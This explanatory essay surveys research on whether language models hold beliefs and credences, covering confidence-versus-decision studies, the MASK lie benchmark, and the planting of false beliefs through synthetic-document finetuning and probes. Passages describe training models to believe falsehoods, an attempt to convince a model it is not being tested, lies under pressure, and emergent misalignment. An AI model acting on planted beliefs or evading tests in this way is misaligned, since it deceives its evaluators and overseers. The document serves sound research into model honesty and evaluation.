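The odds of z are z/(1 − z), and the odds of t are t/(1 − t). The threshold t is the credence at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, and the positive number b measures how sharply the decision depends on z. Suppose t is 0.1 and b is 3. For a patient with z = 0.2, the odds of z are 1/4, which is 2.25 times the odds of t. The odds that the model recommends screening are then 2.25³, or about 11.4 to 1, so it recommends screening about 92% of the time. For a patient with z = 0.05, it does so about 10% of the time.

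The formula has to be simple because one number can encode any behaviour if we can decode it however we like. Suppose a model made its thirteen decisions about a patient by tossing coins. We could record them in the digits of z, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and z = 0.1011001110100 would "predict" every decision without being a degree of belief. Requiring b to be positive rules this out, because a higher z must then make every yes more likely.

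Smolin and Wilder also tried adding a second hidden number for each case and using more flexible curves, but neither change improved the predictions. The second number should have helped if some profiles had made a model cautious without making it think the patient was ill.

### How well the number predicts

The researchers used most of the cases to estimate t and b for each question. For the remaining hundred or so in each domain, they inferred z from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, or inferred z from the decisions and predicted the answers about likelihood. They scored the predictions by concordance, the proportion of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers.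 Less capable models scored much lower.

It is harder to predict a kind of decision that the researchers had not used to fit the formula. They tested this by fitting the formula to two versions of the rules and predicting answers to the third. They then held out domains in the same way, followed by a version and a domain together. For the strongest models, the predictions still put nearly all pairs in the right order and accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. For weaker models, the predictions became considerably less accurate.

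Smolin and Wilder also found that a strong model's stated probability summarizes all its other answers well. For the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of those answers' combined power to predict a decision, measured as the improvement in concordance over guessing, which scores 0.50. For example, if the other answers together had a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability alone had 0.87, the share would be 0.37/0.40, or about 93%.

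Weaker models were more sensitive to wording, and often needed a higher credence to accept a bet than to recommend screening under the equivalent rule. Risk aversion could explain this, much as Amina's need for money on rainy days explained her bets. The strongest models showed little of this effect, and their cut-offs were closest to the ones in their instructions. Smolin and Wilder suggest that the weaker models may still have degrees of belief, since their answers to each version rise and fall with the same hidden number, but don't convert them into probabilities consistently.

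One reason for caution is that all 16 questions about a patient come with the same profile. If sixteen doctors each answered one question, their answers would also be related because they had all read the same facts, and one number per patient might predict those answers fairly well without being any doctor's credence. The weaker models' low scores show that a shared profile is not enough by itself to produce good predictions. A useful further test would be to predict one strong model's decisions from another's stated probabilities. If that worked just as well, the results would be weaker evidence of what each model believes.

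### Does the model know more than it says?

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, including Wilder, 2026) derives two conditions that a stated probability must meet if it is the credence behind an agent's decisions. The one-number model uses both.

The first is that the stated probability must include everything the agent knows about the outcome that affects its decision. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients the same 20% chance of heart disease but diagnoses it only in one group. If people in that group turn out to have the disease more often, the model's decisions reflect information that its stated probabilities leave out.

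The second condition is that as the stated probability rises, the agent's choices must shift towards actions that are relatively better if the patient is ill. In symbols, this sum must never fall as p rises:

Σ qₐ(p) × dₐ

Here qₐ(p) is the probability that the agent chooses action a when the stated probability is p, and dₐ is how much more the agent values that action if the patient is ill than if the patient is well. For example, dₐ might be 1 for "diagnose", 0.4 for "defer to someone else" and 0 for "rule it out". An investigator doesn't need to know the real values, because the condition only requires that some set of values works.

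Yamin and colleagues prove that if both conditions hold, the agent behaves like some roughly rational agent that has the stated credence. A roughly rational agent may choose partly at random, as long as it tends to favour better options. The proof assumes that the value of an action depends only on whether the patient is ill. If the value could also depend on every detail of the profile, we could explain any behaviour by saying that the agent valued behaving that way, as with the strange explanations of Geronimo.

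A model could meet both conditions and still misreport its credence. Yamin and colleagues accept that passing is closer to not being refuted than to being proved right. For example, if a model always stated half its real credence, its stated probabilities would keep the same order and lose no information. Rules with an explicit cut-off can reveal this misreporting. If the model were told to screen patients at 20%, it would start screening those for whom it stated only 10%, unless it misapplied the rule in the same way.

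The researchers tested Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-5 (at high and minimal reasoning) on four diagnostic tasks. They asked for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations so that neither could influence the other. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first condition. To measure the size of the failures, the researchers predicted each patient's true diagnosis from the model's stated probability alone, then from the probability and the decision together. Adding the decision reduced the prediction error by about 15% on average for Llama and by 5% to 6% for the others. On the diabetes task, it reduced the error by about 30% for Llama and made almost no difference for the others.

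Results on the second condition were better. Nine combinations clearly met it, one clearly violated it, and the other six were inconclusive. So the strongest models' stated probabilities were useful but incomplete guides to their behavior.

### Models that bet against their own forecasts

Other studies found much larger gaps. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked each for its confidence in forecasts about real events, then gave it $100 to bet at the odds on a forecasting site. Each model bet on the side its confidence favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models usually bet on the other side. Yet the models' bets were fairly consistent with one another. When the researchers changed how much the models were supposed to value money, the directions of their bets still correlated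 at around 0.9.

The models saw the site's odds only when betting, but learning from those odds would not explain a reversal. Someone who thinks an event is 80% likely and sees market odds of 30% may lower their estimate to 50%, but should still bet that the event will happen. It seems more plausible that the models misunderstood betting. If a model thinks an event is 60% likely and the market odds are 80%, it should bet against the event, because that side is underpriced. A model that took "bet in line with your beliefs" to mean "bet on what you expect to happen" would bet on the event instead. Most of the models had chosen the right side in a trial with a fair coin, but both sides of a fair coin are equally likely, so the trial could not reveal this mistake.

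Pal and colleagues also gave the models trivia questions and told them to use a search tool only if unsure. Models tended to search more when their confidence was low, but the relationship was only moderate for most models and close to zero for some measures of confidence. In a third experiment, the researchers told models that their answers were wrong. Models were somewhat more likely to stand by answers they had been confident in, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent.

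*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found a similar problem when wrong answers were penalized. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses ten, a model should decline to answer unless it is more than 91% confident. The models' stated confidence was informative enough to guide good decisions about when to decline, but they mostly kept answering and lost points.

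### The reasons a model gives

A model may also misidentify the reasons for its decisions. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked models to choose between pairs of options that differed in four attributes. Two drugs, for example, might each have low, medium or high efficacy, safety, durability and ease of adherence. They used a model's earlier choices to estimate how much weight it gave each attribute. Suppose one level of efficacy has a weight of 2 and one level of safety has a weight of 1.2. If drug A is one level more effective and drug B is two levels safer, A's advantage is 2 and B's is 2 × 1.2 = 2.4. The model will therefore tend to choose B, and safety mattered most in that choice.

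These weights predicted 80.4% of choices in new cases. When the models named the attribute that had mattered most, they agreed with the weights only 61% of the time. Disagreement was more common when the two most important attributes were nearly tied (42% of cases) than when one was well ahead (11%).

The weights also seemed to be a better guide to the model's choices than its stated reasons. In 314 cases where the two disagreed, Freedman and Toni removed one attribute at a time from the descriptions. Removing the attribute identified by the weights changed the choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the attribute the model had named. This is evidence against relying on models' stated reasons. It is weaker evidence about their credences, because someone can act consistently on a belief and still be wrong about why they made a choice.

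### Credences that break the rules of probability

Some researchers test whether a model's credences obey the rules of probability. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that credences from different conversations often broke basic rules, such as that the probabilities of all possible outcomes should add up to 1. Stronger models were mostly coherent within a single conversation. But without written reasoning, models did not update accurately by Bayes' theorem, the correct rule for revising a credence given new evidence.

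Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways for a model to take in evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often gave better results than exact Bayesian calculation. If a model's probabilities described the world correctly, the exact calculation should do at least as well, so Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilities don't describe it correctly.

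### Why do the studies disagree?

The studies' results differ partly because they tested different models. Pal and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, some of them small. Smolin and Wilder also found plenty of incoherence in their weaker models. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable pre-trained models updated more consistently. But capability is not the whole explanation. Across Pal and colleagues' experiments, consistency had an average correlation of only 0.51 with accuracy and 0.17 with calibration (whether, for example, a model is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident). Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much smaller models.

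The tasks also differ. Smolin and Wilder put all the evidence in the prompt, told the model to reason first and asked for a single decision. A doubtful user or a market price gives the model something else to respond to. It may give in because training has made it agreeable, without changing its credence. In that case its desires, or something like them, explain the inconsistency, and its stated confidence may have been accurate.

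The largest difference may be in what counts as success. Suppose a game has exactly one werewolf and a model gives each of three players a 40% chance of being it. These credences break the rules of probability because they add up to 120%, but they could still predict which players the model will vote to eliminate, which is all the one-number test requires. Yamin and colleagues checked whether the probability a model gave for a disease matched the average of its probabilities for different groups of patients, weighted by how common it thought each group was. The models often failed this check, and those that acted most consistently on their stated probabilities did not necessarily do better on it.

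People also break the rules of probability and are influenced by wording, as Smolin and Wilder point out, and we don't conclude that they have no beliefs. On the present evidence, the strongest models act on something like a single credence when they answer clear, self-contained questions. It is much less certain that they still do so during long tasks or under pressure from users. Running Pal and colleagues' experiments on GPT-5.6 Terra, with the same patients and games, would help show how much of the disagreement comes from the tasks.

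### What a lie detector has to assume

The MASK benchmark, by Ren and colleagues, can detect lies told under pressure only if its neutral questions elicit what a model believes. It requires the answers to five neutral questions to agree, which filters out most pure guessing. If a model has no view on a yes-or-no question and answers at random, its five neutral answers will all agree one time in sixteen. Its answer under pressure will then differ from them half the time, so MASK would wrongly record a lie on about 3% of such questions.

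MASK also depends on the assumptions that the neutral answers are sincere and that pressure changes what the model says but not what it believes. The second assumption can fail if the instructions contain evidence. For example, a company might tell its chatbot to assure customers that a heater is safe, and mention that engineers have fixed an old fault. The chatbot may call the heater dangerous when asked neutrally and safe when given the company's instructions, and believe each answer when it gives it.

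Smolin and Wilder say that their results provide foundations for tests like MASK. The results support the idea that strong models have stable credences to elicit. They give less support to the assumption that models answer sincerely, because a model that deliberately understated every patient's risk in all 16 answers would fit the one-number formula just as well as an honest one.

### Can we measure a credence at all?

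In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) consider three common methods of measuring language models' credences, by which they mean real mental states that help cause behaviour. They argue that these methods may not work even if models have credences.

The software draws a model's answers partly at random. If we ask the model twice how confident it is, we might get 75% the first time and 90% the second, and at most one of these can be its credence.

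Asking a model the same question a hundred times and counting its answers would average out the randomness, but the counts depend on a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly the software favours likely tokens. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.75 at the standard temperature of 1, that probability rises to 0.9 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to about 0.63 at 2. Changing the temperature presumably doesn't change what the model believes. Keeling and Street accept that using the standard temperature and sampling from all the possible tokens would avoid this distortion, but they argue that we would still need a reason to think that the frequency of an answer matches the model's credence in it.

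The remaining method is to read the token probabilities directly. However, these are probabilities of words, not the model's credence in a proposition. The probability of "yes" understates that credence, because the model might also agree by saying "sure" or "absolutely".

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, offer a way to get from words to propositions. They ask whether it is the case that p, add up the probabilities of every way of agreeing, as(p), and of every way of disagreeing, ds(p), and define the model's credence as

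cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Suppose we ask a model whether cakes bake at 350°F. If it agrees with probability 0.60 and disagrees with probability 0.15, its credence is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.15) = 0.8. This calculation ignores the remaining 0.25, which might go to refusals or irrelevant replies.

Keeling and Street consider nearly the same formula and reject it, because some of that 0.25 may go to words like "probably" or "unsure". Those words also express an attitude to the proposition, and it is unclear how to combine a 12% chance of saying "probably" with a 70% chance of saying "yes". Rewording the question can also change the result. Hofweber and colleagues leave such words out because they regard "I am quite sure" as a comment on one's own state of mind, and they want to be able to check whether that comment matches the credence.

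A bigger problem is that the formula gives a credence of 1 to any model that always answers yes, even if yes is only its best guess. Something like this may happen in practice. Pal and colleagues found that confidence measured by comparing the probabilities of two answers was much less calibrated than the confidence models stated in words, with an average error of 0.43 compared with 0.13. The formula also fails for models that lie, as Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge, so MASK could not use it to detect lies.

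They add that a model trained only to predict text may have no beliefs to measure. A belief is defective if it is false, but a false representation in such a model works as it should if it helps the model predict text. They think later training that rewards truthful answers could give a model states that are supposed to be true.

The one-number approach avoids some of Keeling and Street's objections because it doesn't identify a credence with any single output. A thermometer that sometimes reads a degree too high and sometimes a degree too low still measures temperature, as we can tell from its agreement with other signs of heat and cold. Similarly, a randomly drawn report can be good evidence of a credence if it predicts the model's decisions elsewhere. But Keeling and Street want to know whether the credence is a mental state that causes those decisions, and successful prediction doesn't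 show that it is.

### Would a risk calculator pass?

Suppose a hospital has a simple program that calculates a patient's risk of kidney disease from age, weight and a few other facts. A programmer adds 16 buttons. One displays the risk as a number, another displays "unlikely" or "likely", and the rest compare the risk with a cut-off and display "screen" or "do not screen". One number determines everything the program displays, so the one-number test would predict its answers almost perfectly. This program and similar ones for Werewolf and survey experiments could do better on the test than GPT-5.6 Terra in all three domains.

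Most people would not say that this calculator believes a patient is probably ill. Dennett might, since he is willing to say that a good chess machine has beliefs about its opponent. Lederman and Mahowald could reply that attributing beliefs to the calculator is unnecessary, because anyone with its formula can predict everything it does. Nobody has an equally simple formula for a language model.

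A stricter standard for belief could also require a sensible response to new information. Someone who believes that a patient is ill should become less sure on learning that the laboratory mixed up two patients' blood samples, and perhaps suggest another test. The calculator can't take this information as input. A language model can respond to it, but the 16 questions don't test whether it responds sensibly. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that language models have beliefs, and they want future work to go beyond single decisions.

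A representationalist might find the calculator a more promising candidate for having a belief than a language model in one respect. The calculator stores the risk in a particular place in its memory, and every button uses that stored value. Smolin and Wilder's results don't show that a language model works out any such number before it answers.

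## Does a belief planted by training behave like an ordinary one?

When Smolin and Wilder estimated what a model believed about a patient, they had no independent record of its beliefs to check the estimate against. Researchers can get closer to having such a record by planting a belief themselves. If they train a model on documents saying that cakes should be baked at 450°F, they know which claim they trained in and how the model answered before. Any new tendency to use 450°F must come from the training. It helps that the claim is false, because the model could have learned a true one elsewhere.

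Researchers who train a model to believe a false fact still can't be sure that it does. If a test finds no belief, the test may be poor or the training may not have worked. But they can run the same test on a model they have only told to pretend to believe the fact, and if that model passes, passing isn't enough to show belief. Slocum and colleagues found that a pretending model did well when asked directly about the false fact or asked to choose between the true answer and the false one.

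They therefore tried to measure what they call belief depth, or how closely a planted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. They checked whether the model applies the fact, whether it keeps to it when challenged, and whether its internal activations resemble those for true statements.

### Three ways to plant a fact

The researchers used 24 false facts and graded them by how plausible a model would find them. The cutoff in the table is the date when the model's original training data ends.

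| Grade | Number of facts | Example of a false fact |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Event before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022 |
| Event after the cutoff | 5 | The US abandoned its April 2025 tariff plan within days |

The cake fact, which also includes advice to use frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract, is in the egregious grade. But it is a much smaller error than another fact in that grade, that 2 + 2 has different answers in different places.

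For each fact, the researchers wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it was true. They then tried three ways of getting Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to believe it:

- **Prompting.** Another model wrote 20 sets of instructions that presented the fact as convincingly as possible, and the researchers used the most effective one. The weights stayed the same.
- **Direct editing.** An algorithm changed the weights that link a subject to an answer, so that "the optimal temperature for cake baking" would lead to 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers made a separate edit for each claim in the description.
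- **Synthetic document finetuning.** A language model wrote 40,000 documents that treated the fact as true, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. Llama then trained on them in much the same way as it had first trained on text from the web, with 40,000 ordinary web documents mixed in.

### Does the model use the fact?

The tests of generality checked whether a model would use a fact without being asked about it. Some were practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or making a web page with a sample recipe. Others were about consequences, such as the safety rules a commercial bakery needs for high temperatures. The rest required rough estimates, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends partly on how hot its ovens run because heat affects how long they last.

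With both prompting and synthetic documents, the models used most of the planted facts, although they used egregious ones less often in practical tasks. Direct editing mostly failed, often planting one aspect of a fact without the rest. Models trained on synthetic documents in English also kept to the planted facts when answering questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

Models trained on reworded copies of a single description answered direct questions about as well as models trained on varied documents, but they were much less likely to use the fact elsewhere. Direct questions alone would not have revealed this difference.

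Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each response fitted the false world or the real one, and the researchers excluded the responses it labelled ambiguous. This can make a model look more committed to the false belief than it is. Suppose that 40 out of 100 responses clearly assume 450°F, 10 clearly assume 350°F and 50 are ambiguous. The score is then 40/50, or 80%, although only 40% of the responses showed the belief. The problem is probably worst for practical tasks, because for those the judge was instructed to label a response ambiguous whenever it was in doubt.

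### Does the model stand by the fact?

The researchers then challenged the planted facts in three ways. They told a model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer using common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a passage that stated the planted fact, and had a second model argue against the fact over four turns of conversation.

| Test | Prompting | Direct editing | Synthetic documents |
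|---|---|---|---|
| Practical tasks | Uses most facts, except egregious ones | Mostly fails | Uses most facts, except egregious ones |
| Consequences and estimates | Usually uses the fact | Mostly fails | Usually uses the fact |
| Instruction to doubt | Belief falls sharply | Fails | Belief falls slightly |
| Finding errors in a passage | Often rejects the fact | Fails | Rejects mainly the least plausible facts |
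| Debate | Often gives way | Fails | Usually holds, less so for egregious facts |

Kansas voters actually rejected the 2022 amendment. When the researchers told the prompted model to doubt what it had learned, it said that the amendment had been rejected. The model trained on documents still said that it had passed, by 52% to 48%. When they asked each model to find the errors in a passage that made the false claim, the prompted model identified the vote result as an error. The trained model quibbled about whether a six-week abortion ban was still blocked and then repeated that the amendment had passed.

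The tests of generality alone would have suggested that the prompted model held the belief, but it abandoned the claim under questioning. Abandoning a claim doesn't always show that someone never believed it. If a colleague tells you that a shop is shut, you might believe him, and you should change your mind when you learn that he was joking. The instruction to doubt may have worked in the same way, since the prompt was the model's only reason to think that the amendment had passed. The error-finding test is more revealing, because the prompted model also gave the real figure of 59% against, which nobody had supplied, so it had kept the correct information all along.

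Slocum and colleagues planted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before it answers, and encouraged it to look for contradictions. Its belief in the facts hardly changed with up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning. For baking cakes, it acknowledged that 350°F was common advice but still chose the planted figure of 450°F. Models switched positions partway through their reasoning at most 10% of the time. The researchers suggest that current training doesn't encourage models to question deeply held beliefs. If so, the fact that a belief survives long reasoning is weak evidence that it is deeply held, because a model might stick to almost any claim it started with.

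Before planting anything, the researchers measured how plausible the original model found each false fact by having it choose between the false answer and the true one. The probability it gave the false answer accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between facts on most tests. When they asked the model to rate each fact's plausibility, its ratings predicted the results much less well.

### A model with two laws of gravity

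One result is hard to describe as either belief or disbelief. The researchers trained a model to accept that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. Compare the real law with the planted one:

real: F = Gm₁m₂/r²

planted: F = Gm₁m₂/r³

Here F is the force between two masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r, and G is a constant. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter under the real law and to an eighth under the planted one. The model used the planted law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers asked it to critique a passage that stated this law, it could identify the law as false.

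On Schwitzgebel's account, this model partly matches the stereotype for believing the planted law. It resembles his example of Geraldine, who denies that her son smokes marijuana but grows suspicious when he comes home late. The model relies on the planted law when calculating and rejects it when checking somebody's text. That description is more accurate than a credence of 0.5, because the model doesn't hesitate over the problems.

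A representationalist would want to know what produces the pattern. The network may represent both laws and use one or the other depending on the type of question, in which case it may have two conflicting beliefs that it never uses together. Or it may believe only the real law but have acquired a strong habit of calculating with the planted one, like Ben, who drives towards a bridge he knows is closed. To choose between these explanations, we would need to know whether the model represents the real law while it is using the planted one.

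The model may also be playing a role, writing as if it lived in a world with different physics until someone asks for its own judgement. Slocum and colleagues have some evidence against this for more plausible false claims. When a false answer would have caused real harm, models trained on documents were much more likely than models told to pretend to stick to false claims that were subtle or about past events. The researchers don't report the same gap for egregious claims, such as a false law of gravity, so role-play remains a possible explanation there.

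The critique question is also leading, because it includes the claim that the passage contains something false. A reader who has to find an error will naturally choose the least plausible sentence, even one they would otherwise have accepted. Models were also sometimes better at finding the falsehood when told that a different model had written the passage than when told that they had written it themselves. The content was the same, so the critiques reflect how willing the model was to criticise as well as what it took to be true.

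For these reasons, "partial belief" seems the best description of the gravity case. It fits what the model did without assuming an explanation that the tests can't confirm.

### What the probes found

Slocum and colleagues also probed the models' activations. They trained a standard probe on 200 true and false statements about which category something belonged to, such as whether a description of an airline was about a company or a plant. They then applied the probe to the planted facts and counted a belief as successfully planted if the probe classified the planted claim as true and the original one as false. For example, it had to classify 450°F as right for baking cakes and 350°F as wrong.

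The probe detected planted beliefs for most facts after both prompting and training on documents, though not for the most egregious ones. For the prompted models, this matched the tests of generality, even though those models gave up the facts when challenged. Perhaps they believed the facts until they were challenged. When the researchers added the instruction to doubt, the probe's readings moved back towards the truth, more so for prompted models than for document-trained ones. But a probe that detected only what is treated as true in the current context might give the same readings.

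A stricter test looked for any consistent difference between planted falsehoods and real knowledge. The researchers planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller Llama model, and also used 20 facts they had not planted. They trained a probe to separate true statements from false ones on 59 of the 60 subjects, then tested it on the one left out. They repeated this for each subject to find which planted falsehoods the probe still classified as true, despite being trained to detect them. They included the planted true facts to keep the probe from simply detecting that a fact came from synthetic documents.

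This adversarial probe detected most of the false facts. It missed all the facts about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before the cutoff, but only when the model had learned those facts from documents.

Slocum and colleagues take this to mean that only the most plausible planted facts look like real knowledge on the stricter test. They also warn that a detectable difference between planted facts and real knowledge doesn't show that the model disbelieves the planted facts. You might remember learning a fact from a comic book, which sets it apart from other things you know, and still believe it. The adversarial probe seems to have relied partly on such a difference. It responded to features of the activations associated with hypothetical situations and with things being normal or unusual, and the synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than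 ordinary web text.

### One model for any false fact

Training a separate model for every fact is expensive. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model that would believe any fact they put in a marked place in its instructions. They trained it on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact stated before each document, so that it learned to continue as if the stated fact were true. Then they tested it on new facts.

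The main measure, the belief rate, is the proportion of responses that act on the fact without mentioning the instructions as its source. The total includes ambiguous answers, which avoids the problem in the earlier study. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the belief rate on simple questions rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 facts, and to 0.86 after 10,000. On questions about consequences and rough estimates, the model came close to models trained on documents about each fact separately, except for facts about events after the cutoff. It was worse at holding its position when a user twice said it was wrong.

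The results for a larger and newer model, Qwen3.6-27B, were less encouraging. It acted on the facts about 90% of the time, but did so without mentioning its instructions at most 20% of the time. Requiring the model not to mention its instructions is a strict standard. If our household assistant says there is beer in the fridge because the camera shows some, nobody would conclude that it doesn't believe there is beer. So Qwen3.6-27B may believe the facts and remember who told it, or it may just be going along with its instructions. We can't tell which from the belief rate.

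Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded the smaller model for using a fact without mentioning where it came from. The belief rate went up, but they note that the model may only have learned to leave out the source. To check, they used a tool that shows which words a middle layer of the network points towards. When the original model was given a false fact in its instructions, words such as "false" and "wrong" came up often. In the trained model, these words came up no more often for the planted facts than for true ones, both before and after the extra rewards. This suggests that the model was not silently rejecting the planted facts, at least in a form the tool could detect.

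One possible use of planted beliefs is to convince a model that it is not being tested. In early trials, the method did not clearly work better than putting the same statement in ordinary instructions. For facts about the model's own situation, Sutradhar and Roger don't claim to have planted a belief, because behaviour alone can't show whether the model believes such a statement or is only complying with it.

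### Planted and ordinary beliefs compared

The fairest comparison with ordinary beliefs is an experiment in which Slocum and colleagues made up web search results. When the results described the real facts in detail, a model with a planted false belief often changed its answer. The researchers also gave the original model results that described the false facts in equal detail. For most kinds of fact, it gave up the truth about as readily as the trained model gave up the falsehood, so by this measure the planted beliefs were about as firm as the ordinary ones they had replaced.

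In other respects, planted beliefs differ from ordinary ones. Models sometimes bring up planted facts in unrelated conversations, which people don't do with ordinary beliefs, such as that cakes bake at 350°F. For example, a model with a planted story about an ALS drug might mention the drug when someone asks about careers in healthcare policy. Slocum and colleagues reduced the problem by mixing in web documents and starting every synthetic document with the same marker, but the models still mentioned planted facts somewhat more often than the original models did. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found a similar effect inside models. An automated investigator could often work out what the training had been about by comparing activations before and after it, even when those activations came from the first few words of random text.

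Planting a false belief can also disturb a model's other beliefs. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including Hogwarts and a river the researchers had invented. Models trained on documents about a single false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* reports that after such training, including on the cake fact, probes were less accurate at separating true statements from false ones on other subjects. The paper also reports a shift after training on mathematics, so the falsehoods may not be the only cause.

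Models also acquire planted beliefs in a strange way. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of each document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The models could recognise the notice when asked, but training on the documents still planted all but the egregious facts about as well as it did without the notice. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, likewise found that training on documents that flag a claim as false can make a model believe the claim. A careful human reader would not form a belief this way, but models may also ignore such warnings in their original training, so some of their ordinary beliefs may have the same origin.

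In a model's original training, a fact appears many times among unrelated and sometimes conflicting texts. In these experiments, the model is trained on tens of thousands of documents that all agree, in one short period at the end. The researchers also adjusted their methods until they scored well, so the results show how deep a planted belief can be when someone tries to make it deep. Finally, the planted facts were isolated. A model can switch from 350°F to 450°F without changing many of its other beliefs, but a belief about whether people can trust their government, for instance, is connected to many others.

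Slocum and colleagues found that larger models, up to 72 billion parameters, held planted beliefs at least as firmly as smaller ones. GPT-4.1, the most capable model they tested, was among those that held them most firmly. Sutradhar and Roger say that their method could make beliefs harder to plant in more capable models, which may be better at detecting when a stated fact conflicts with their existing knowledge. They leave testing this to future work. Neither study tested a model as capable as the best ones of late 2026.

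## Is the belief held by the model, a persona or a single conversation?

Training on false documents changes the weights that a model uses in every conversation. If the training works, the model gives 450°F as the temperature for cakes to nearly everyone who asks, and it seems natural to say that the model believes this. Other beliefs depend on the conversation. Suppose Anna's conversation with our household assistant contains a camera image of beer in the fridge, and in a separate conversation her brother has just told the assistant that he drank it all. The assistant tells Anna that there is beer and tells her brother that there is none. Pooling these answers would give a credence of 0.5, which doesn't describe either conversation.

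*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) describes a model that plays Charles Darwin in 1882 and denies all knowledge of DNA. In another conversation, the same model can explain DNA to a biology student. We have to decide whether one believer gave both answers before we call them inconsistent.

### Candidates for the believer

Let h be the text already in a conversation and c whatever comes next. The dispositional profile of that instance is then

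π_h(r | c) = π(r | h, c)

The model's whole policy π determines π_h for every conversation. People who disagree about whether the model, a persona or a single conversation holds the belief can therefore agree about everything the model would do. Their disagreement is about which responses a single set of beliefs has to explain.

| Candidate | Contexts in its profile | What would count as inconsistency |
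|---|---|---|
| The weights | Every possible context | Any two conversations that disagree, unless something excuses one of them |
| An instance | Every continuation of one conversation | Disagreement between continuations, without new evidence |
| A persona in one conversation | Continuations in which the same character speaks | Disagreement while that character is speaking |
| A persona across conversations | Every context that brings out the character | Disagreement between its conversations, unless their evidence differs |

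We can reasonably attribute beliefs about facts learned in training to the weights, since nearly all conversations agree on those facts. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports three objections by the philosopher David Chalmers to treating the model as the thing we talk to: it is an abstract function, it doesn't change during a conversation, and its behaviour varies too much between contexts for one coherent description. We could answer part of the last objection by excusing role-play, as Schwitzgebel excuses Joe's lies about his beer. But this doesn't help with Anna and her brother, because both answers were sincere and sensible.

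Chalmers (2025), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that when we talk to a language model, we are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. He says these entities have "quasi-beliefs", a term that leaves open whether they are beliefs in the full sense. The entities are virtual because no single machine runs a conversation from start to finish. One reply may come from a server in New York and the next from Texas. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, a forum post, compares this to an online shopping cart, which is one cart however many computers store it.

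Sometimes a company switches a conversation to a different model partway through. Chalmers thinks that the same entity continues, while Beckmann and Butlin think that a new mind takes over. Beckmann and Butlin cite an experiment in which Claude had to write a line rhyming with "He saw a carrot and had to grab ...". Its activations already represented the word "rabbit" before it began the new line. If another model took over after the line's first words, "His hunger", it would receive those words but not the plan, and might end the line with "habit". This argument is good for unwritten plans but weaker for the belief that there is beer, because the new model would also receive the camera image and would probably go on saying that there is beer.

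Something larger than the model could also hold the belief. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) lists six ways to draw the boundary of an AI self, and one includes the whole system built around a model. If the household assistant saves a note about the beer and reads it at the start of every conversation, the belief may outlast any single conversation.

If every response had its own believer, no model could contradict itself, and its beliefs would predict nothing about what it did next. Removing most of the contradictions is therefore not a good enough reason to choose the smallest unit.

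### Can a character be a believer?

Shanahan warned in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) that words like "believes" encourage people to see language models as more human than they are. In 2023 he and two colleagues proposed describing chatbots as playing characters. On this view, a model might play a doctor in one conversation and a Shakespearean villain in the next, and what the villain says tells us little about what the model believes.

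Beckmann and Butlin think that some characters are stable enough to be candidates for minds. They use "persona" to mean a stable, recurring set of dispositions that we can interpret as a character with broadly coherent beliefs and values. One example is the helpful assistant that developers train a chatbot to be. Another appears in emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model malicious on unrelated subjects. A third is "Aura", Chalmers's name for the apparently conscious being that some people report meeting in long conversations with chatbots.

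If a conversation drifts from the assistant to Aura, we could say either that one believer has replaced another or that a single believer has changed character, as the railway worker Phineas Gage did after an iron rod went through his head. Beckmann and Butlin point out that Aura would have access to everything the assistant had worked out earlier in the conversation. That favours counting one believer, though they don't think it settles the matter.

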